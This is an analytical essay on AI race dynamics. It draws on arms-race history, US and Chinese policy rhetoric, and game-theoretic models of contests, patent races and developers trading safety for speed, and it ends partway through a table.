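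The original fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and its bomb would have been a catastrophe, so even a modest chance of one could justify an American project. But the project, which cost about $2 billion, continued after this reason was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left when he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. By then, the project had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan.

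The Germans had made the opposite mistake of thinking they were ahead. When a group of German physicists in British custody heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it.

The second case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which stood to operate most of the new American missiles, tended to give higher estimates than the other services. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

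In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States had more, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary throughout, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

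Khrushchev's bluff had helped create an American lead in long-range missiles. Historians often cite the Soviet shortage of these missiles as one reason he sent shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962. His successors spent years trying to overcome the American lead, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### The language of race in Washington

Talk of an AI race became common long before the technology was powerful enough to decide a war. In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described this view as commonplace among governments. It argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from what the idea of an arms race might lead them to do.

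In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They warned that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Their concern makes sense if the rhetoric lowers each side's confidence that its rivals will hold back.

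The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan proposes to win it by removing regulations, building data centres faster and spreading American technology around the world. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than China's. Defined this way, the race is a contest over market share, which is zero-sum even if both countries' profits grow.

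According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, some key members of the Biden administration had feared a different race, in which the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two ideas of a race can lead to opposite policies. A government trying to keep China from building powerful AI will withhold chips, while one that wants the world to depend on American technology may prefer to sell them, as Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have argued.

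Transformer also describes who has gained from the idea. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's advice to the government on the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests such as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist making a similar argument for a moratorium on state AI laws.

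People can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China have legitimate concerns. Transformer also has a possible interest, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The rewards for warning about China may still help explain why a mistaken belief could last. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which accurate beliefs drive out inaccurate ones if people meet at random. Inaccurate beliefs can survive in the model if people deal mainly with others who share them or feel pressure to conform, and influential figures can profit from creating such groups.

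### The language of "win-win" in Beijing

Chinese officials prefer to talk about cooperation. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly proposed mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and "win-win cooperation" as the basis for relations with the United States. His 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains.

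This language also serves China's interests. American export controls are the most obvious example of the measures the initiative condemned, and China, which has too few advanced chips, would benefit from freer trade in them. Talk of shared gains may also appeal to poorer countries that China wants as customers and diplomatic allies.

China has competitive aims too. In 2017, its government published an AI plan with goals for 2030. Transformer describes the aim as becoming "a world leader", while CNAS says "the global leader". The Chinese text calls for China to become the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation, which can mean "major" or "primary". An American official could therefore read the sentence as a plan to be among the leaders or to come first.

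*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, is more candid than the official slogans. It welcomes the two presidents' agreement in September to use their AI dialogue, but argues that strategic competition will not soften because the technology has become too important. It describes the rivalry as a "technological security dilemma", in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs tighter ones.

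### Whether China is racing

In 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh called the story of a race to decisive superiority over China a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misrepresents what China is doing and could bring about the race it describes. An article in Transformer, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote, gives some of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy for AI, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power for a single large project.

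However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build human-level AI. Their companies spend much less than American ones, but this may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer chips and less money, Chinese companies would have little reason to stake everything on ever-larger models. If so, China's priorities could change when the shortage ends. A published strategy also doesn't rule out a secret project, although a very large concentration of chips would be hard to hide.

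One incident suggests that American rhetoric can weaken advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures. A single remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it fits the mechanism Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had feared.

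### When the rival is real

Governments can also be too slow to recognise a rival. Jervis warned that people who understand the spiral may mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear. Many British officials in the 1930s blamed the First World War on needless hostility and thought Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but it helped Hitler prepare for war.

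Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Americans then argued over whether to rush to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters said that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness.

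A country can take a rival seriously without treating every question as zero-sum. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Gina Raimondo (2026) argues that the United States should try to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. She was commerce secretary when the Biden administration imposed its chip controls, so she does not deny the rivalry.

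Supporters of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did, according to the online essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Whether a state should hold back depends heavily on whether such a claim is true. In one example from the earlier model of a race to superintelligence, a state facing a 20 percent risk of catastrophe should hold back only if it was at least 44 percent confident that its rival would too, but that figure assumed that the state's choice would not affect its rival's.

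Suppose instead that China will either copy whatever the United States does or race regardless. The United States then has no chance of racing alone, which makes racing less attractive. It would do better to hold back if it thought the chance of China copying it was more than 31 percent. If losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, the confidence needed falls from 80 to 44 percent. An American government that overlooks its own influence on China could therefore choose to race when, by its own values, it should have held back.

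## How competition for a prize drives speed and spending

Rivals that decide to race must also decide how hard to compete. In the games described so far, each side could only race or hold back, and racing had a fixed cost. Economists have built other models in which each side chooses how much to spend, and many of these predict that the rivals will together spend much of what the prize is worth. These models leave out any danger from haste, so they isolate the effect of the prize.

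### Buying a better chance

In the best-known model, from the economist Gordon Tullock, spending is like buying lottery tickets, and a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties competing for office by buying advertisements. In Tullock's model, a party that buys three-quarters of the advertising has a three-in-four chance of winning.

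If the prize is worth V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

Extra spending raises the firm's chance of winning at a rate of Y/(x + Y)², so the firm should keep spending until VY/(x + Y)² falls to 1. With n equal firms, Y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Together they spend (n − 1)V/n. For a market worth $10 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

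| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

Two firms competing for a prize together spend half its value, and ten firms spend 90 percent, although each firm's chance of winning is the same as if they had all spent a dollar. Restraint fails, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm can gain by outspending a rival that holds back. If the prize is worth 10 and two firms both cut their spending from 2.5 to 1.25, each can expect a profit of 3.75. But if B spends 1.25 and A spends 2.29, A can expect 4.18.

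When anyone can join, firms spend the rest of the prize too. Suppose entering costs $100,000. Firms will keep entering until the expected profit only just covers that cost, which happens at ten firms. Together they then spend $9 million competing and $1 million entering, which adds up to the full $10 million prize.

Total spending can exceed the prize if firms overestimate their own strength. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies contestants who overrate the effect of their effort. If each firm believes its own dollars count double, ten firms would spend a total of $14.9 million competing for a $10 million market, because each thinks it can cheaply improve its odds against the other nine. With only two such firms, the total would be $4.4 million, slightly less than two realistic firms would spend, because each thinks it is already well ahead.

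### When the highest spender always wins

In the basic form of Tullock's contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. Other contests reward a lead in spending more heavily. If each firm's chance were proportional to the square of its spending, the same firm would win four times in five, and two equally matched firms would together spend as much as the prize is worth.

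*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyzes the extreme case, in which the highest spender always wins and the others lose what they spent. Suppose two equal firms, A and B, compete for a market worth $10 million. If B predictably spent $4 million, A could win by spending a dollar more. In equilibrium, each firm therefore chooses its spending at random, with every amount from zero to $10 million equally likely. A firm that spends x million dollars then wins with probability x/10, so its expected profit is 10(x/10) − x = 0, whatever it spends.

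The two firms spend an average of $5 million each, so their average total equals the $10 million prize. In half of such contests, their combined spending exceeds the prize. Baye and colleagues proved that average total spending equals the prize for any number of equal contestants.

Contestants spend less when they are unequally matched. Suppose winning is worth $10 million to A but only $6 million to B, perhaps because B would need more effort to achieve the same result. B will never spend more than $6 million, so A doesn't need to either. In equilibrium, B stays out 40 percent of the time, and their combined spending averages $4.8 million. A wins 70 percent of the time and expects a profit of $4 million, while B expects to break even.

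### The dollar auction

A contestant that can see its rival's spending may keep raising its own. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction of a dollar bill in which the second-highest bidder must also pay. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains how the bidding passes a dollar. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. If A stops, A loses 95 cents, but if A bids $1.05 and wins, A loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice.

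Both bidders are right to ignore what they have already bid, since they will lose that money whatever they do, so neither is committing the sunk cost fallacy. They need only consider that raising the bid costs another 10 cents and might win a dollar, which is true whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or $20.

Whether a raise makes sense in a dollar auction depends on how likely the rival is to stop. Suppose the first bid is 5 cents, each new bid adds 5 more, and the bidder who is behind gives up with a probability of 10 percent at each turn. A raise then costs 10 cents and wins a dollar one time in ten, so it breaks even. The auctioneer collects 95 cents on average, but more than a dollar in about a third of auctions. This average is consistent with *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017), which proves that, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, no equilibrium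 brings in more than the value of the prize on average.

Real bidders often overspend. Shubik found that he could auction a dollar at parties for more than a dollar, preferably to a large crowd in high spirits that had not yet stopped to calculate. Contestants in laboratory experiments also tend to overspend.

Bidders who know each other's limits can avoid the escalation. Suppose each has exactly $2.50. A bidder who has reached $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to bid $2.50 and win the dollar, so a rival with a lower bid should give up. For the same reason, a bidder at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. The first bidder can therefore open at 60 cents, and the second should not bid.

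### Research that could succeed at any time

In these contests the prize exists whether or not anyone spends money on it. Spending on research also brings the technology sooner, so not all of it is waste. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built this into a model of a race for a patent. Each firm makes one investment at the start, which fixes its discovery rate, h. A firm with a rate of 0.2 a year would take five years on average if it worked alone. If a is the combined rate of its rivals, r is the interest rate and c(h) is the cost of the investment, the firm can expect

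Vh/(a + r + h) − c(h).

The fraction is the value of the prize, reduced for the chance that a rival wins it first and for the time the firm has to wait.

Suppose that two firms compete for a patent worth $100 million, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the cost in millions of dollars is 300h², so that doubling the rate costs four times as much. The table compares a race with the plan that would maximize the two firms' combined profit:

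| | Race | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's discovery rate | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Each firm's investment | $12.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Average wait for the discovery | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Each firm's expected profit | $32.2 million | $37.1 million |

The firms invest so much more in a race because each ignores the losses it causes its rivals, which a joint plan would count. When a firm raises its discovery rate slightly, its expected payoff before costs rises at a rate of (a + r)V/(a + r + h)². The part containing r is a true gain, because someone wins the prize sooner. The part containing a comes from races that the rivals would otherwise have won. In the example, a is 0.20 and r is 0.05, so four-fifths of what one firm gains at the margin is the other firm's loss. Loury concluded that a fixed number of competing firms will each invest more than is best for them as a group.

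He also found that when more firms compete, each invests less, because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, reversed the first of these results by changing when firms pay. In their version, a firm pays most of its costs year by year until someone makes the discovery. If c is now the yearly cost and F is a fixed cost at the start, the firm can expect

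(Vh − c)/(a + r + h) − F.

When firms pay only while the race lasts, having more rivals leads each firm to work faster, because it is more likely to lose the prize if it delays and has to pay for less time. A firm may still spend less in total, because the race ends sooner.

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) combined the two versions by letting firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers as they go. Extra rivals could then raise or lower each firm's effort. A government therefore can't assume that a new competitor will make existing firms work harder, or that losing one will make them reduce their effort.

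### When rivals can see each other's progress

Vickers also pointed out that these are not really models of races, because nobody can be ahead. A firm that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to a discovery than one that started yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens when experience counts and firms can respond to each other.

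In one simple model of a patent race, a firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent would repay the costs of one firm, but not of two that both raced to the end. As each firm continues its research, it gets closer to the point where carrying on would be profitable even against an active rival. The firm that started first will reach that point first, and from then on nothing can drive it out. The second firm can foresee this, so it never starts, even if it is only a day behind and would have had an almost equal chance of making the discovery.

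The race continues if the firm behind might take the lead. When research has several stages, a less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary discovery first, and its more experienced rival may then give up. Secrecy can also let the firm behind take the lead. In one model, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late, and in each period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one.

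Suppose the patent is worth $10 million, one step costs $0.5 million and two steps in the same period cost $2 million. The firms' behaviour depends on the gap between them:

- If they are level with four steps to go, both take two steps in each period. They finish in two periods, having spent $8 million between them. A firm with no rival would have taken four periods and spent $2 million.
- If one firm has one step left and the other has two, the follower gives up 70 percent of the time and otherwise takes two steps to try to draw level. The leader can't see which it has chosen, so it takes two steps 60 percent of the time to be safe.
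- If the gap is two steps or more, the follower gives up and the leader slows to one step per period.

A more valuable patent would make tied firms race for longer and would encourage a follower one step behind, but it would not bring a follower two steps behind back into the race. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that the sooner firms learn of each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to end the race. In this model, openness about progress therefore shortens the race and saves money compared with secrecy.

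In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, two players take turns and can see everything. The eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects its pace only in the first stage, if at all. A player that is more efficient, more patient or keener to win can have the advantage even when it is further from the finish, and its rival may then give up despite being in front.

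When luck affects progress, a follower always has some chance of winning, so it slows down instead of stopping. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race. One more success changes little for either firm when they are far apart, but when they are level it makes one the favourite and may discourage the other.

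*The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments* (Lynch, 2004) found that jockeys in Arabian horse races rode the second half faster when dropping a place would cost them more prize money and when their closest competitor was nearer. In a laboratory patent race, Kassab and Xie (2025) likewise found that players put in the most effort when they were tied.

These results suggest that a technology race will be most intense between close rivals and that a clear lead may calm it. But a competitor falling behind in a patent race can only keep spending or stop, whereas a state losing a military race could also resort to theft or an attack.

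### What a consolation prize changes

So far the loser has received nothing. If the winner of a Tullock contest gets W and each loser gets L, everyone receives at least L whatever they spend, so they compete only for the difference. V in the formula becomes W − L, the winner's advantage. With two firms and a market that is still worth $10 million in total, the results in millions of dollars are:

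| Winner gets | Loser gets | Each spends | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The same formula shows when a larger prize makes competition worse. If the market grows to $1 billion and the winner gets $505 million and the loser $495 million, each firm still spends only $2.5 million. If the split is 60 to 40, each spends $50 million, a hundred times what it spent with the same split of $10 million. Greater abundance therefore eases competition in this kind of contest only if the absolute gap between first and second place stops growing.

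In practice, losers often earn something because they can imitate the winner. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) models imperfect patents, under which the loser also earns a profit after paying the costs of imitation. That profit reduces the incentive to race, but it can also reduce the incentive to do the research at all. If second place were as profitable as first, each firm would prefer to wait for the other to pay for the discovery.

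How much a winner should get depends on the technology. Billette de Villemeur and co-authors find that where demand is growing fast and is hard to predict, firms tend to wait for each other, and the law should keep imitation from becoming too cheap. Where demand is steadier and firms have too much incentive to imitate, it can be best to make imitation so costly that firms race to be first, sometimes with the winner taking everything. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) finds that when a contest designer has a fixed prize budget, giving all the money to the winner is best only if the budget is small.

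### When a race is worth its cost

The joint plan in Loury's model was better for the two firms, but the public might prefer the race. Inventors rarely capture the full value of what they invent, because customers benefit and other researchers build on the results. In a survey of competition and innovation, Gilbert cites studies that found that research earned a higher return for society than for the firms that paid for it.

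Suppose the invention in the example is worth S to society, including the winner's $100 million prize. The race costs $17.2 million more than the joint plan and brings the invention about two years sooner. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the earlier arrival is worth about 7 percent of S. The race is therefore better for society if S is above roughly $235 million, or 2.35 times the prize. A medicine that saves many lives would easily exceed that threshold. If a product mostly takes customers from a similar one, however, S may be smaller than the prize, which would make the race a waste.

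The answer also depends on how much it matters to have the invention sooner. If a government discounted future benefits at only 1 percent a year, while the firms still used 5 percent, S would have to exceed about $915 million. Someone who cares almost as much about people in the distant future as about people today therefore has less reason to hurry, because a two-year delay only slightly reduces a benefit that lasts for centuries.

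Duplicated effort is less wasteful if the rivals try different methods. Two teams that each have a 50% chance of success will both fail half the time if they use the same method, but only a quarter of the time if their methods are unrelated. A single project could also pay for both methods, but its managers might be too sure of their favourite to fund the alternative.

Rivals can also learn from each other. In Fang and Denrell's model (*Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, 2021), firms improve by imitating better practices, which they find more easily among several well-matched competitors than in an industry with one dominant firm. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite evidence that competition in patent races leads firms to disclose their innovations sooner. This learning increases the public benefit of a race but reduces the winner's advantage, so firms may invest less. However,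 players in Kassab and Xie's experiment invested more after benefiting from a spillover in the previous round.

Because these effects oppose each other, economists have no general rule that more competition produces more innovation. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) describes recent work in which the effect of competition depends on how intense the rivalry is, what the technology is like and how the research proceeds. Licensing can sometimes keep the benefits of competition while avoiding some of the waste, because a rival that can buy the leader's results doesn't have to repeat the work. Billette de Villemeur and co-authors find that simple licensing schemes leave society better off.

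The $235 million threshold also holds only if an invention is equally safe whether it arrives in two and a half years or four and a half. If rushing made an accident more likely, the benefit would have to be larger to justify the race.

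## How racing reduces safety

Rushing makes accidents more likely if safety work uses time or resources that a developer could have spent on getting ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Results from several mathematical models of this trade-off differ on whether developers behave more safely when they know how close their rivals are, and on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make them more careful.

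### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

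A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call e, the winner's advantage, "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which would give it an expected payoff of almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking the leader is better if

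s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e.

The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than d/e, or it will lose. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins at d/e and would only be adding risk. If d is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Winner's advantage (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
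| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried to keep 60 percent safety, the second team would get 0.36 by letting it win and almost 0.40 by overtaking it. At 50 percent safety, both choices are worth 0.30, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking.

The leader always wins in this equilibrium, just as it would if both teams were completely safe. Cutting corners only lowers both teams' expected payoffs, the leader's from 1 to 0.5 and the second team's from 0.6 to 0.3.

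A worse disaster makes the teams more careful because it lowers e, which is the difference in value between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. If a disaster were no worse than losing, e would be 1. If winning were worth 1 more than losing, and a disaster were 4 worse than losing, e would be 1/5, and a leader ahead by 0.2 could be completely safe.

### How many rivals there are and what they know

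To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, because neglecting safety can raise a team's score by at most 1. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by taking risks.

They then compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. If n teams all choose safety s, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit it cuts, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, with a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

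s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is above 1. In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. In the third, all capabilities are public and the d/e rule applies.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Winner's advantage (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All are public |
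|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. This happens with public capabilities because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the only two teams in a race. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In those cases only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

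Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in most rows, because close rivals then know that they are close. But private knowledge is more dangerous when both e and μ are low, as in the fifth row.

This result seems to contradict the patent race models described earlier, in which openness about progress shortened the race. A firm in those models gave up to save money when it learned it was well behind, whereas a team in this model spends nothing by staying in the race, so it keeps up the pressure on the leader unless the gap is at least e.

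### When a small lead is not decisive

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relax two of the model's assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In their version, which has two teams, a team whose score is higher by g wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mg)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 6, a team ahead by 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. If m is 1, it wins 55 percent of the time. They expect a more decisive race if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and a less decisive one if nobody knows which methods will work.

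Less decisive races are generally safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners. They can also reverse the result that public knowledge of teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, that result held only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, teams quickly become more careful when they learn they are far apart. Teams that know only their own capability can never be sure that the race is decided, so they keep taking risks.

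At those values of e and μ, however, the original formulas give a risk of 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private. The simulation is therefore better evidence that openness helps in an uncertain race than that it does much harm in an extremely decisive one. Openness may also help rivals slow down together. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

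The second assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues instead model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. This makes the race more dangerous because the loser is often the weaker team, which takes more risks, and because each team relies partly on the other's precautions.

For example, suppose that two teams don't know their capabilities, e and μ are both 1, and the higher score always wins. If only the winner's safety matters, each team chooses a safety level of 50 percent. If both teams' safety matters equally, each chooses 25 percent, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Safety falls because a team that gets nothing from losing cares about safety only if it wins, and in the second case its own precautions do only half as much to protect it.

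### Promising to share the prize

In the original model, a smaller e can make a leader safer. One way to reduce e is a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors to test whether it would also make a race safer.

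Let t be the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and let v be how much a firm values donated profits compared with winning and keeping them. The clause changes the firms' choices exactly as if the winner's advantage had fallen from e to

e(1 − t)/(1 − t + vt).

In the example with a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.4, the leader could keep only 50 percent safety. If the firms value donated profits at 80 percent of profits they keep, a pledge to donate 56 percent of the prize halves e to 0.2 and allows the leader to be completely safe. Despite the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89 because it no longer faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. The second firm's rises from 0.3 to 0.71.

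Firms can also benefit from signing the clause before they know who will lead. With two firms, e at 0.5 and μ at 2, each is better off pledging the whole prize if it values donated profits at least about 60 percent as much as profits it keeps. With five firms, the threshold falls to about a third because the race is much more dangerous.

But the clause works only if the losing firm values the donations. If v were 0, the formula would leave e unchanged, because the loser would be no happier to see its rival win than without the clause. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would lose by signing, because it would give up profits without reducing any risk.

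The most serious difficulty is making the winner keep its promise. A company that had built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to resist a court that ordered it to pay. Some prizes, such as a government's decisive military lead, are also harder to give away than profits.

### When the risk falls on the risk-taker

The main model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) involves a different kind of accident, in which a developer that ignores safety may lose everything it has earned while its rival is unharmed. Ignoring safety also lets a developer work faster, for example one and a half times as fast as a careful one, and the first to finish takes the prize.

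In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the developers earn along the way. Let p be the chance of a setback for a developer that always ignores safety. The model counts payoffs per round of development, so finishing sooner is worth more. If the prize is worth 1 per round to a careful developer that wins alone, the four payoffs are approximately:

- R = 0.5, because two careful developers finish together and share the prize
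- T = 1.5(1 − p), because a careless developer always beats a careful one unless it suffers a setback
- P = 0.75(1 − p), because two careless developers share the prize but finish sooner
- S = 0

Different values of p therefore produce several of the games described earlier:

| Chance of a setback | Game | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Both are careless, and both prefer this |
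| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Both are careless, though both would prefer to be careful |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Being careful pays only for a developer more than 50% confident that its rival will be careful |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Being careful pays even for a developer that is less confident than that |

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to predict which behaviour will spread, including in the stag hunts. They simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, but occasionally make errors or experiment. Carelessness usually spreads if p is below 78 percent, and caution if it is above. Adding developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change the threshold.

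The paper concludes that regulation is useful only between 33 and 78 percent, where developers become careless even though they would be better off being careful. Above 78 percent, developers become careful without being forced. The paper also concludes that below 33 percent, safety rules would reduce social welfare by slowing innovation.

That last conclusion conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which more safety always benefits the teams as a group. The models differ partly because faster development has value in Han and colleagues' model but not in Armstrong's. Han and colleagues also define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. A company that risks only its own investment might accept a 30 percent chance of a setback, but outsiders whom the accident would harm might not.

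The reported results still hold when a setback also affects rivals. This is because the setbacks destroy earnings, and a careful developer facing a careless one in a short race would earn almost nothing anyway. If a disaster left a careful developer much worse off than losing the race, both developers would have more reason to want rules.

The length of the race also matters. When the chance of a setback was 60 percent, careful developers did best if the prize was so distant that earnings along the way mattered more than winning it. In a short race with the same risk, careless developers took over.

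### Splitting an industry into more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power and talent, between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, such as ten small ones instead of two large ones, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, so the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

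A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Let each firm's chance of winning be its share of all the resources that the industry spends on speed, and let the chance that the winner causes a disaster be the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, the losers get nothing, and a disaster costs every firm 1. In equilibrium, n equal firms each spend a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of their resources on speed:

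| Firms | Spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
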